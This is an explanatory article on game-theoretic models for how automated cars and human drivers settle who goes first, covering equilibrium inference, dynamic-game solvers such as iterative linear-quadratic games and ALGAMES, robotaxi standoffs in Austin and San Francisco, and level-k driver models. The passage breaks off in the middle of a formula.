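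A driver with a green light still does better to go as long as the chance that the other driver runs the red is below 4/103, or about 3.9%. Real lights add a short all-red phase, during which either driver would gain by going alone, but drivers facing a red light usually can't see whether the other light is red too, so they still do best to wait. When a driver can see that the cross street is empty, obeying the light is no longer self-enforcing, and only fines and habit keep the driver waiting.

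A power cut on 20 December 2025 knocked out many of these signals in San Francisco. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, says its cars are designed to treat a dead light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But Fortune's *what happened when waymo robotaxis met a san francisco blackout* (2025) reports that many of the cars stopped where they were or pulled over, some blocking intersections, and that the company suspended its service until the following evening. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that a Waymo car can ask a remote worker for advice and typically proceeds once it gets an answer. Waymo later attributed the long waits to a backlog of these requests. By that account, the cars had a rule for who goes first but were delayed by checking whether it was safe to apply.

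### Conventions and arrival order

Most encounters have no traffic light. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't arrange it beforehand. Many chose Grand Central Terminal, and most chose noon. Schelling called such answers *focal points*. They stand out, so each person expects the other to think of them too. A *convention* is a solution that people expect because everyone already uses it, such as driving on the right.

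At a merge, the natural focal point is arrival order, so whoever would get there first goes first. This works well when one car is clearly ahead, but near a tie the drivers may disagree about who is first. Suppose each driver estimates the gap between the arrival times with an independent random error whose standard deviation is half a second. If the cars would arrive at the same time, then in a quarter of encounters both drivers believe they are first. If one car is a full second ahead, this falls to about 2.2%. The gap has to reach about 1.5 seconds before crashes become as rare as in the mixed equilibrium.

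Drivers could adopt a margin and go only if they believe they are at least a second ahead. In an exact tie, both would then go in only 0.05% of encounters, but both would yield in about 95%. A larger margin reduces crashes but causes more standstills, and no choice of margin eliminates both. Traffic codes therefore often add a second rule for ties, such as giving way to the driver on the right. Drivers can follow that rule without estimating time, but it fails when four cars reach a four-way stop together, because each has another car on its right.

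### Movement as a signal

Drivers can also break a tie by edging forward at walking pace. They can still stop at that speed, so if both do it, the result is an awkward halt instead of a crash. If the penalty for a clash is 5 instead of 100, each car in the mixed equilibrium moves with probability 1/2, and exactly one moves half of the time, up from about 7.5%. If each attempt is treated as a new game, the chance that the tie lasts beyond five attempts is 1/32, about 3%.

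Creeping forward also changes the game. A car with its nose over the line has less distance left to cover, so the other driver has more reason to expect it to go and to wait for it. Braking early delays a car's arrival, which turns a near tie into a clear order with the other car first. Randomness also matters because, without it, two cars with identical software in mirror-image positions could creep and stop in unison forever.

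Evidence suggests that road users settle these encounters mainly through movement, although people often credit eye contact and hand waves. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, observed 701 encounters between vehicles and pedestrians at six places in three European countries. Horns, flashed headlights and hand gestures were rare at every site. Pedestrians who answered a questionnaire afterwards said they relied more on what the vehicle did than on signals from the driver. Encounters between two drivers may differ, but gestures seem unlikely to matter more there because a driver behind a windscreen is usually harder to see than a pedestrian.

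For an automated car, this is fairly good news. It cannot make eye contact, but it can measure speed and position accurately.

### Working out which equilibrium the others are playing

A car can use these measurements to infer which order the other driver expects. It computes several equilibria, predicts what the other driver would do in each, and gives more weight to the equilibria whose predictions match what it observes.

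In a version of the merge game with invented speeds, car B approaches at 10 metres per second. B would hold its speed in the equilibrium where it goes first, and slow by 1 metre per second every second in the one where it yields. Car A initially considers the two equilibria equally likely, and assumes that B's actual speed varies around the predicted speed with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second.

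| After | B's measured speed (m/s) | Predicted if B goes first | Predicted if B yields | Probability that B yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 9.3 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 69% |
| 2 seconds | 8.4 | 9.3 | 8.3 | 92% |
| 3 seconds | 7.5 | 8.4 | 7.4 | 98% |

Each prediction starts from the last measured speed. If B had instead braked to 8 metres per second within the first second, a single reading would have raised the probability above 99%. Firm early braking is a clear signal because it is so unlikely under the other hypothesis.

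Peters and colleagues applied this idea to road users who choose both steering and speed, where no one can simply list the equilibria by hand. In their game, each player wants to reach a known goal with little effort and at low speed while keeping away from the others. They looked for *local* Nash equilibria, in which no player gains from a small change of strategy. A search for these can end in different equilibria depending on where it starts, and the method exploits this:

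1. The computer generates many random starting strategies, each an S-shaped path for every player, and runs the search from each of them.
2. Every tenth of a second, it observes where everyone is. It updates each solution, starting from the previous one, and compares the movement that the solution predicted with what happened.
3. It multiplies the weight of each solution by the probability of the observed positions under that prediction, using a bell curve for the errors.
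4. It merges solutions that have become the same equilibrium.
5. It takes the equilibrium with the largest weight and carries out the robot's part in it.

The method does not average the equilibria, because the average is usually not something a person would do. In the merge game, averaging going first and going second would make a car arrive at the same moment as the other.

Peters and colleagues first counted the equilibria in simulation. Two players whose paths crossed had two equilibria, one for each order of passing, and whoever went first had a slightly lower cost. Three players had eight. In six of these, the players passed one at a time, with one equilibrium for each possible order. In the other two, all three players curved around a common centre at almost constant speed, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and these two equilibria had the lowest costs for every player.

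They then tested prediction in 100 simulated three-player runs in which the robot only observed. The comparison method picked one equilibrium at random and recalculated it after every observation. Both methods predicted well at the start and end of the ten-second horizon, since both were given everyone's position and goal. In between, when the players settle who passes when, inference significantly reduced the error.

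In another 100 runs that included the robot, costs were lower for the robot and the other players when it inferred the others' equilibrium and joined it than when it stuck to a random choice. With five players, the robot gained even more, because a random choice is less likely to fit with what four others are doing.

Computing time limits the method. With three players, the computer tracked 50 solutions. Finding one from scratch took about 50 milliseconds, but updating one took just under 2, so updating all 50 took roughly the tenth of a second available. With five players and 150 solutions, a full round of updates took 19.7 seconds. The average fell to 3.2 seconds as solutions merged or dropped out, but that is still about thirty times the time available. The program used a single processor thread, though much of the work could run in parallel.

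The results show that the inference works when its assumptions hold. The "humans" in the tests were computer players who followed an equilibrium of the same game, with goals and costs that the robot knew exactly. Peters and colleagues also assumed that people use subtle cues to agree on an equilibrium, which the robot then only has to identify. This assumption fails when two drivers are both still hesitating, because they have not yet agreed. The method also cannot infer an equilibrium that none of its starting points leads to. Peters and colleagues left a study with real people for future work.

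Choosing the most likely equilibrium can also be rash. After one second in the table above, the most likely order is that B yields, with a probability of 69%. If A had to commit then, going would be worth about −29.6 and yielding about −1.7. A should wait until the probability that B yields passes 96%, which happens in the third second. Replanning ten times a second reduces the problem, since the car can still change its plan until it runs out of room to stop. Peters and colleagues planned to try methods that use all the weights.

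### Standoffs between robotaxis

In October 2026, pedestrians filmed three driverless taxis facing one another: a Waymo, a Zoox (Amazon's robotaxi) and a Tesla Cybercab (Herger 2026, *First Robotaxi Triell*). A report by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), places the jam on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars on both sides, where the Waymo and the Zoox had met head-on. According to the person filming, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab repeatedly backed up and came forward again, without clearing the way.

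Neither account quotes any of the companies or says how the jam ended, so the only evidence is a video and one witness. FOX 4's *Driverless robotaxis to expand into more US cities* confirms that Zoox carries passengers in Austin, which makes the location plausible, but it does not mention the jam.

快科技 infers that the cause was separate software that cannot negotiate priority between brands, but the video does not establish this. If the witness is right, the Waymo was claiming the road and the Cybercab was trying to give way, as they should if they had settled on the same order. The obstacle may have been the third car or a lack of space to back into. Finding out would require the cars' logs, which would record what each planner predicted about the others.

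Software had less time to settle who would go first in another Austin case, from early November. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) draws on photographs and posts by Chase Dowling, who was riding in the Cybercab. The photographs show one Waymo nose to nose with the Cybercab and another close behind it. Dowling said the first Waymo had turned right into the wrong lane. The Cybercab could not reverse because of the car behind it, so there were no longer two orders of passing to choose between.

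*Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo* (Shaikh, 2026) describes a video of a February encounter in Austin, in which a Tesla robotaxi swerves away from a Waymo that appears to cross the yellow lines while turning. The Tesla gave way and the Waymo went through, a workable but uncomfortable outcome. Waymo had not commented when the article appeared.

On 6 December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco until an employee arrived (ABC30, *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco*). Two of them appeared to have touched, one apparently while pulling out of a driveway, according to Zhou (2025), in *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*. The third had stopped in front of them. A car may stay put after a collision for reasons unrelated to priority, so this case is weak evidence about negotiation,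 but it does show that having the same software in every car is not enough to prevent a jam.

### Could cars simply tell each other?

For radio messages between vehicles to settle who goes first, they would have to convey intentions. The standard American safety message, defined in SAE J2735, mostly describes what a car is doing now, giving its position, speed, heading and braking several times a second. That helps a car detect others around a corner, but two cars waiting nose to nose can already see what the other is doing.

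Letting each car announce "I am going" does not settle who goes first. Each would like to send that message and have the other back down, so the cars face the merge game again when choosing messages. A shared lottery avoids this problem. Both cars send a randomly chosen 0 or 1 at the same moment. If the numbers match, the car with the lower identification number goes first, and otherwise the other car does. As long as one car chooses at random, the other has an even chance of going first whichever number it sends, so it gains nothing by rigging its choice. The lottery works like a fair traffic light, giving each car an average payoff of 0.5, and neither car gains by disobeying the result. The numbers must arrive together, since a car that read the other's number first could always win.

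To stay safe when messages are lost, each car can wait until it has received the other's number and won the draw. A lost message can then leave both cars waiting but cannot send both forward. The same rule would leave an automated car stuck among human drivers, who send no numbers. Peters and colleagues add that people and robots may struggle to explain their plans to each other. In most encounters, then, an automated car still has to infer intentions from the motion cues, context and traffic rules that Rahmani and colleagues list.

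Messages between cars also can't create space on the road. In the November case, even if the Cybercab had immediately agreed to let the Waymo pass, it would have had nowhere to go until the car behind it moved.

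## How does a car compute an equilibrium while it is moving?

A car has to find the possible equilibria before it can compare them to infer which order of passing another driver expects. A few lines of algebra are enough to find them in the merge game and the gap-sharing game. But on a road, every player chooses steering and acceleration many times over several seconds, and the computer has a fraction of a second to find an equilibrium before the situation changes.

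### Driving as a dynamic game

In a *dynamic game*, players act repeatedly, and each action changes the situation in which everyone acts next. Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, set one up for two cars and a pedestrian whose paths cross at an intersection. It has four parts:

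- The *joint state* x describes everyone at once. Here it is a list of 14 numbers: a position (two numbers), a heading and a speed for each player, plus the angle of the front wheels for each car.
- The *dynamics* give the next state from the present state and everyone's actions: x(k+1) = f(x(k), u₁(k), …, u_N(k)). They contain the physics of the vehicles, such as the fact that a car cannot slide sideways into a gap.
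- The *running cost* is what each player pays at every moment. A car pays for straying from the centre of its lane, for departing from its preferred speed and for hard steering or acceleration. If two players come closer than a set distance d, each also pays a multiple of (d − their actual distance)².
- The *horizon* is how far ahead the game runs, here 5 seconds in steps of a tenth of a second.

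Each player tries to minimise its total running cost over the horizon. With three players, two controls each and 50 steps, the players' plans contain 300 numbers, and each player's best choice of its own 100 depends on the other 200. The hierarchical Stackelberg planner avoided solving this problem during driving by using a table computed beforehand for two cars. The methods below search for an equilibrium while the car is moving, and only near the present situation.

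### Fixed plans and strategies that react

An open-loop plan is fixed in advance, while a feedback strategy reacts to the current situation. For a single driver who meets no surprises, both lead to the same path. With more than one player, they generally lead to different paths even if nothing unexpected happens, as *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* (2024) points out.

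A longer version of the gap-sharing game shows why. Suppose cars 1 and 2 can adjust their speeds twice before the third car joins. Each car's cost is the sum of the squares of its own two speed changes, plus the square of the gap still missing at the end.

With open-loop strategies, each car picks both of its changes at the start and treats the other car's changes as fixed. Its cost is lowest when each of its changes equals m, the gap still missing at the end. The four changes and m must add up to 2, so 5m = 2 and m = 0.4.

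The calculation for feedback strategies starts with the second step and works backwards. If a gap of r is still missing after the first step, the second step is the ordinary gap-sharing game with r in place of 2. Each car contributes r/3, which leaves r/3 missing and gives each car a penalty of 2r²/9. In the first step, each car minimises the square of its own change plus 2r²/9, which gives a change of 4/13, or about 0.31, per car.

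| | Each car's first change | Each car's second change | Missing gap | Each car's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Feedback | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

In the feedback game, each car holds back at first because the other will later make up part of the shortfall. A car gains nothing by holding back against a fixed plan, since the other car will not respond. Feedback strategies leave both cars slightly worse off, but they are a more realistic description of two drivers who can see each other.

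Open-loop plans, which are fixed in advance, work badly when a driver does something unexpected. If car 2's driver is distracted and does nothing in the first step, cars that stick to the open-loop plan leave 0.80 of the gap missing. Cars with feedback strategies each contribute 0.56 in the second step and leave 0.56 missing. *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (2023) notes that open-loop equilibria lack strong time-consistency, which means that once someone has deviated, the rest of the plan may no longer be an equilibrium.

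Replanning fixes much of this. If the cars solve the open-loop game again after the distracted first step, each contributes 0.53 and 0.53 stays missing. A car that keeps replanning with open-loop strategies reacts to other drivers, but it still chooses each action as if they won't respond to it, as car 1 did with its first change.

### Iterated best response

The simplest way to search for an equilibrium is *iterated best response*. The computer fixes one car's plan, finds the other car's best response, fixes that, and repeats until neither plan changes. In the original gap-sharing game, suppose car 2 starts with u₂ = 0. Car 1's best response is 1, car 2's reply is 0.5, car 1's next reply is 0.75, and car 2's is 0.625. The numbers approach 2/3 from both sides. Each reply halves the error, so ten replies make it about a thousand times smaller.

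Each reply is an ordinary planning problem for one vehicle, which existing software can solve. But convergence can take many replies when the cars affect each other strongly. If both cars count the missing gap 100 times as heavily, each reply removes only 1% of the error, and the same thousandfold improvement takes about 700 replies. In a traffic game, each reply is a full optimisation over several seconds of driving.

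The process may also never settle. Suppose one driver on a two-lane road wants to stay in another car's slipstream, and the driver in front wants nobody close behind. Whenever the front car changes lane, the other follows, and the front car's best response is to change back, so this game has no pure equilibrium. The merge game has two, but the cars must take turns responding to be sure of reaching one. If both start by yielding and respond at the same moment, they switch to going, then back to yielding, and so on forever.

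Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2021), in *ALGAMES*, compared their own solver with iterated best response on a simple problem in which players were penalized for coming close to one another. Their solver was 4 to 10 times faster. They add that iterated best response is theoretically guaranteed to converge only under extremely restrictive conditions.

### Potential games

One class of games rules out endless cycles. In a *potential game*, a single function tracks every player's incentives: when any player changes its own action, the function changes by exactly as much as that player's cost. The gap-sharing game has such a function,

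F(u₁, u₂) = u₁² + u₂² + (2 − u₁ − u₂)².

If only car 1 changes its action, u₂² stays the same, and the other two terms of F are car 1's cost. The same holds for car 2. At the lowest point of F, neither car can reduce its cost alone, so that point is a Nash equilibrium. Setting the derivatives to zero gives u₁ = u₂ = 2/3, as before. The computer can therefore minimise one function instead of solving a game. Iterated best response also works, because every improvement by either car lowers F, so the cars cannot return to an earlier pair of actions.

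The two cars' total cost differs from F because it counts the missing gap twice, once for each car. The total is lowest when each car contributes 0.8. Each car's cost is then 0.80, compared with 0.89 at the equilibrium. Minimising F predicts what two self-interested drivers would do, which here is worse for both than agreeing to contribute 0.8 each.

Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Potential Game-Based Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, worked out which driving costs guarantee a potential function. It is enough that each player's cost has the form

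α · Vᵢ(uᵢ) + β · Σ Vᵢⱼ(uᵢ, uⱼ), with Vᵢⱼ(uᵢ, uⱼ) = Vⱼᵢ(uⱼ, uᵢ),

where the sum runs over the other players j. The first term depends only on the player's own plan and can cover speed, comfort, fuel and staying in lane. The second covers interactions between pairs, such as the danger of a collision, and must be the same for both members of a pair. The potential function adds up everyone's own terms and counts each pair once. If each player also chooses from a finite list of manoeuvres, at least one pure equilibrium exists, and iterated best response stops after a finite number of steps.

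Researchers disagree about how often real traffic meets this condition. According to Liu and colleagues, most cost functions in earlier work on automated cars already have this form or need only slight revision. Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari (2026), in *A Data-Driven Structural Decomposition of Dynamic Games via Best Response Maps*, call the condition restrictive and say that it generally fails in competitive encounters. Both views can be right, because the costs that engineers write down may differ from the costs that players actually have. For example, a cyclist and a lorry driver do not have the same stake in avoiding a collision with each other.

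*Game Projection and Robustness for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that such one-sided interactions can break the condition and gives a method for extending potential games to them. It also examines how far the costs in the car's model can be from the other drivers' real costs before the solution changes, since the two very likely differ.

### Iterative linear-quadratic games

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues took a route that needs no potential function. Some dynamic games are easy to solve, namely those in which the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic. Real traffic games are neither, but close to any particular set of paths they look nearly so. The algorithm repeatedly solves the easy game that best resembles the hard one:

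1. *Roll out.* Starting from the present state, the computer simulates everyone's movement under their current strategies. This gives a reference path for every player.
2. *Linearise.* At each time step, it replaces the dynamics with a straight-line approximation. If δx is a small departure from the reference state and δuᵢ a small departure from player i's reference action, the departures follow dδx/dt ≈ A·δx + Σ Bᵢ·δuᵢ.
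3. *Approximate the costs.* It replaces each player's running cost with a quadratic function of the same departures.
4. *Solve.* It solves this linear-quadratic game exactly, which gives every player a feedback strategy.
5. *Take a small step.* It moves the strategies only a little way towards that solution, and returns to step 1 until the paths stop changing.

The fourth step uses *coupled Riccati equations*, which are solved backwards from the horizon, like the two-step gap game. In that game, a missing gap r gave each car a penalty of r² at the end and 2r²/9 one step earlier. If S is the coefficient of r², each step backwards replaces S with S(1 + S)/(1 + 2S)². In a traffic game, each player has a matrix in place of S. The equations are coupled because each player's best reaction depends on the others' reactions, so the computer must find all the players' matrices together at each time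 step.

The resulting strategy for player i has the form

uᵢ = ûᵢ − Pᵢ·δx − η·αᵢ,

where ûᵢ is the reference action, Pᵢ says how strongly the player reacts to departures from the reference path, and αᵢ is the correction to the plan itself. The step size η is between 0 and 1. At η = 1 the algorithm often diverged, because the new paths lay so far from the old ones that the approximations no longer held. A small value such as 0.01 usually worked. In single-driver planning, a computer can choose the step by checking that the cost goes down. That test is not available in a game, where a change that lowers one player's cost may raise another's.

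The algorithm solved the three-player intersection in under 0.25 seconds on one thread of a 2017 laptop. One car sped up to pass in front of the other, then slowed and steered left to give the pedestrian room. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also ran the algorithm on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, as it crossed a room where two people were walking. The robot planned 10 seconds ahead and replanned every quarter of a second. Each new search started from the previous solution and finished in under 50 milliseconds. When one person made a sharp turn that the game had not predicted, the next plans steered the robot around them. The robot moved slowly indoors and a motion-capture system tracked everyone, so the 50-millisecond figure was not measured on a car using its own sensors.

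The work per time step grows with the cube of the number of players and with the cube of the size of the joint state. Each extra car also enlarges the state, so doubling the number of cars raises the theoretical upper limit on the work 64-fold. This growth is still much slower than the exponential growth of a stored table.

No theorem guarantees that the algorithm converges, and its answer depends on the starting guess. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues ran it from 500 random starting strategies on a problem in which three people want to exchange places in a narrow hallway while staying a metre apart. Nearly all runs ended in one of three sensible patterns, in which one or more people gave way. Six did not converge, and the researchers replaced them with new starts. Five more converged to paths that brought people within half a metre of one another. These five failures are more worrying because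 the algorithm appeared to have succeeded. A moving vehicle can start from its previous plan, which probably makes such results rarer, but the study did not measure this.

When the algorithm converges, it reaches an equilibrium of the final approximation. This approximation leaves out some of the ways players' costs and actions affect one another, so the result may not be an equilibrium of the original game.

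Fridovich-Keil, Rubies-Royo and Tomlin (2019), in *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics*, made the algorithm converge faster and more often in simulated intersections, overtaking and roundabouts. They described each car by its position and velocity in fixed directions, instead of by heading and speed. This makes the dynamics exactly linear, so the algorithm can skip the second step and make larger updates at the end. In a simple car model, however, the conversion divides by the car's speed, so it fails when the car is stationary. They therefore added costs that keep players away from such states, which is a drawback at junctions, where cars often have to stop to yield.

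### Collisions as shared rules

All these methods penalize near-collisions, and each player weighs that penalty against comfort. In the gap-sharing game, both cars leave a third of the gap missing because closing it would take too much effort. Raising the weight on the missing gap to 100 leaves only 0.01 missing, but no finite weight brings it to zero, and very large weights make the calculation slow or unstable. The alternative is to require that the cars never overlap.

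Such a rule changes the kind of game, because each car's choices now limit what the other is allowed to do. A *generalised Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone to another strategy that the shared rules allow.

Suppose the two cars must together open the whole gap, so that u₁ + u₂ ≥ 2, and each minimises only its own discomfort, uᵢ². If each contributes 1, neither can do less without breaking the constraint. The same is true if car 1 contributes 0.5 and car 2 contributes 1.5, or if car 2 contributes everything. Every way of dividing the 2 between them is a generalised Nash equilibrium. A Stackelberg leader would contribute nothing, since the follower would then have to open the whole gap. Le Cleac'h and colleagues consider this overly aggressive and therefore prefer Nash solutions.

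Their solver, which they first presented in 2019, was an early one fast enough for replanning on the move. It attaches a price to breaking the shared rule and adjusts the price until the rule holds:

1. For the current price, it writes down the condition that no small change of plan would lower a player's cost, including the price of breaking the rule. It does this for all players and adds the equations of motion.
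2. It solves all these equations together by Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces curved equations with straight-line approximations.
3. It raises the price wherever a plan still breaks a rule, makes the penalty for violations ten times stiffer, and repeats.

In the gap game, with the solver's own settings, each car contributes 0.5 in the first round, about 0.955 in the second and 0.9996 in the third. The final split is equal because both cars face the same penalty. Le Cleac'h and colleagues show that whenever their solver converges, the two cars in any pair face the same penalty for a potential collision, which they interpret as a kind of fairness. The equal penalty is a by-product of the method, and human drivers need not accept it.

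They compared the solver with iterative linear-quadratic games, which treated the rules as heavy penalties. The figures are average times for a 5-second plan.

| Simulated scenario | Players | ALGAMES (ms) | Iterative linear-quadratic games (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp merge | 2 | 38 | 104 |
| Ramp merge | 3 | 89 | 197 |
| Ramp merge | 4 | 860 | 705 |
| Intersection | 2 | 50 | 752 |
| Intersection | 3 | 116 | 362 |
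| Intersection | 4 | 509 | 1,905 |

ALGAMES was faster in five of the six cases, but adding a fourth player slowed it greatly, and it lost its speed advantage at a ramp. It found a solution in 99.5% of 1,000 three-car merges with slightly different starting positions. The failures typically began with a guess in which one car drove through another, and the solver could not separate them.

When ALGAMES started each search from its last plan and looked 3 seconds ahead, it updated about 69 times a second on average. Each update took an average of 14 milliseconds, but the standard deviation was 72 milliseconds, so a car also has to be ready for much slower updates.

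Le Cleac'h and colleagues also tested whether the solver prevents the freezing robot problem. In 100 simulated merges onto a crowded motorway, a planner that expected every other car to hold its speed waited for all of them to pass in 85% of runs, while ALGAMES merged between them in 96%. This is good evidence that shared planning finds gaps that fixed forecasts miss. But the baseline's forecast was very crude, and computers drove all the other cars.

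### Solvers in 2026

Recent papers address different remaining difficulties. *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (Zhang and Tsiotras, 2026) checks whether a solution really is an equilibrium. *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations* (Liu and Liu, 2026) spreads the calculation over successive moments. *Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Käfer, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) includes the choice of lane. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Naidja, Rahal and colleagues, 2026) puts its planner in a full-sized car.

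| | Road users | Computing time | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Tsiotras | 2 to 8 cars in simulation, 4 on a track | Typically under 130 ms for 4 cars | Simulation and miniature race cars |
| Liu and Liu | 5 cars | 2 or 3 Newton steps every 0.24 s | Simulation |
| Käfer and colleagues | 6 cars, 4 lanes | 297 s | Simulation |
| Naidja and colleagues | 2 cars | 20 to 49 ms | Real car and a human driver on a closed track |

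Solvers such as ALGAMES stop when no small change of plan has any first-order effect on a player's cost, but this can also happen at a bad plan. If a car is heading for the exact middle of a parked van, a slight swerve to the left is as good as one to the right, so the slope of the cost is zero even though going straight is the worst choice. To detect such plans, Zhang and Tsiotras also check the curvature of the cost in every direction the rules allow. They get this from the number of positive and negative eigenvalues of a matrix that the solver has to build anyway. If the curvature is wrong for some player, they add the smallest correction that fixes it, which tends to push the search away from these plans.

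In simulated merges and intersections, the new solver was substantially faster than both ALGAMES and iterative linear-quadratic games for every number of cars. With up to ten random starts in the merging game, it found a confirmed local equilibrium in every case with up to seven cars and in 98% of cases with eight. Repeated starts take extra time, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers nearly 4 metres in 130 milliseconds. The number of possible collisions to check grows with the square of the number of cars. With eight cars and 20 time steps, the problem has 2,880 constraints.

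Liu and Liu's planner solves each game only approximately. Two games a quarter of a second apart are usually almost the same, so the planner shifts the previous plan forward, improves it with a few Newton steps and acts on the result. Liu and Liu use a potential game, so the steps only have to minimize one function. While the five cars were far apart, the approximation stayed close to the full solution. The errors grew around the middle of the intersection, where the cars were closest together and the games changed much more from one moment to the next. A third Newton step reduced the average error.

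Käfer and colleagues deal with choices such as which lane to drive in. Newton's method can adjust an acceleration slightly, but lane choices have no in-between values. If a car can move left, stay or move right at each of 29 moments, it has nearly 70 trillion possible sequences before the road's edges rule some out. Their method, based on *graphs of convex sets*, draws a point for every safe gap in every lane at every moment and links two points if the car can get from one gap to the other in time. Inside each gap, position and speed vary smoothly. The best plan is the route through this graph with the lowest total penalty. The computer first solves a much easier problem in which the car can be split between routes, and in the tests the answer was almost always a single whole route.

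The cars then take turns choosing their best plans given the others' current plans, a method called iterated best response. Each car's cost depends only on its own driving and the cars interact only through the safety rules, so the sum of their costs serves as a potential function. With six cars, the plans settled after two rounds. But the calculation took 33 times as long as the 9 seconds of driving it covered, so the method cannot yet steer a moving car. Käfer and colleagues suggest reusing parts of each graph from one round to the next. They also note that the equilibrium can depend on which car goes first in the calculation.

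All these solvers require every player's costs as input. Rabbani and colleagues drop that requirement for the other car. Their planner learns from past encounters how the other car responds to each plan, then treats this response as a separate equation and solves it together with its own. The result approximates a Nash equilibrium, and how closely depends on the accuracy of the learned response. If the planner instead put the response into its own cost before minimising, it would become a Stackelberg leader, as in the gap-sharing game. Rabbani and colleagues tested the method in simulated two-car races.

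Naidja and colleagues' planner searches for an equilibrium with a swarm of candidate solutions, each a pair of plans for the automated car and the human. A pair's score is the sum of what each driver could gain by switching to a different plan, so an equilibrium scores zero. In the gap-sharing game, the Stackelberg outcome would score 0.08 because the leader could still gain that much by doing more. The candidates move towards the best pairs found so far. The planner compares each pair only with a random sample of alternatives, so a better plan may exist even when the score is zero.

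On a test track near Versailles, the planner controlled a Renault Zoé that turned left at an intersection while a human driver turned left from the opposite side. In one run, the Zoé slowed to about 2 metres per second and crossed after the human had cleared the junction. In another, it crossed first while the human was still well short of the junction. These runs show that such a planner can drive a real car despite delays and noise that simulations leave out. They provide less evidence about negotiation, because in both runs one car was out of the way before the other arrived.

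## What if drivers reason only one or two steps about each other?

A car can use a Nash equilibrium to predict another driver only if that driver is playing the same equilibrium, which requires each to predict the other correctly and choose the best response without error. Two strangers on a slip road may not do either. Economists have developed models that relax these assumptions to explain how people play unfamiliar games in the laboratory, and traffic researchers have adapted these models to driving.

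### Level-k reasoning

In *level-k reasoning*, which the economists Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson helped to develop in the 1990s, each player thinks only a limited number of steps about the others. A level-0 player follows a fixed rule and ignores what the others might do. A player at any higher level k best-responds to players it assumes to be at level k − 1:

sᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = BRᵢ(s₋ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾).

This removes the circularity between forecast and plan, because the calculation starts from the level-0 rule and stops after k steps.

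Suppose a level-0 driver in the merge game ignores the other car and goes. A level-1 driver expects this and yields, since −1 is better than −100. A level-2 driver expects the other to yield, and goes. A level-3 driver yields, and the choices keep alternating at higher levels.

| Drivers who meet | What happens | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 and level-2 | The level-2 driver goes first | −1 and 2 |
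| Two level-1 drivers | Both yield | −2 each |
| Two level-2 drivers | Both go and crash | −100 each |

The level-2 drivers crash even though they reason further than the level-1 drivers, because each is wrong about the other.

In the gap-sharing game, if a level-0 car does nothing, the higher levels match the successive rounds of iterated best response, which approach the Nash value of 2/3. Misjudging the other car's level therefore matters less as the levels rise, whereas in the merge game it can cause a crash at any level.

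In the *cognitive hierarchy* model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, each player assumes that the others are a mix of all the lower levels, in the proportions in which they occur, rather than all exactly one level lower. The player then chooses the best response to that mix. The share of players at level k is e^(−τ)·τᵏ/k!, a Poisson distribution in which τ is the average number of steps. That average is about 1.5 in experiments, according to *CHARMS* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2025). About 22% of players are then at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2. In the merge game, a level-2 driver now expects 40% of the others to go. That makes going far too risky, so the driver yields, as does everyone else above level 0. Crashes happen only when two level-0 drivers meet, in about 5% of encounters.

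### Training level-k drivers

A best response in the merge game takes one comparison of two numbers. On a motorway, it is a strategy that covers a great many situations. Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation*, found such strategies by *reinforcement learning*, in which a computer improves a strategy by trial and error and comes to favour actions that earn more reward. They worked upwards one level at a time:

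1. They wrote the level-0 strategy by hand. On a simulated three-lane motorway, a level-0 driver brakes when the car ahead is too close or getting closer, otherwise holds its speed, and never changes lane.
2. They placed one learning driver among level-0 drivers and trained it until its average reward stopped improving. This gave the level-1 strategy.
3. They gave every other car the level-1 strategy and trained a new driver among them, which gave the level-2 strategy.

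They stopped there because experiments very rarely find people who reason at level 3.

Like people, the simulated drivers perceive the road only roughly. They sort the distance to each of five neighbouring cars into close, nominal or far, and each car's relative movement into approaching, stable or moving away. Together with the driver's own lane, this makes 3¹¹, or 177,147, possible observations. For each observation, the strategy sets the probabilities of seven actions, such as braking hard or moving left. The reward gives a weight of 10,000 to keeping other cars out of a safety zone, 5 to speed, and 1 each to headway and to avoiding unnecessary manoeuvres.

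Only one driver learns at a time, so each round is an ordinary single-driver problem, however many cars are on the road. Albaba and Yildiz (2020), in *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory*, replaced the table of observations with a neural network, which can handle far more situations, and trained drivers up to level 3. The network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step it moves its estimate towards

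r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

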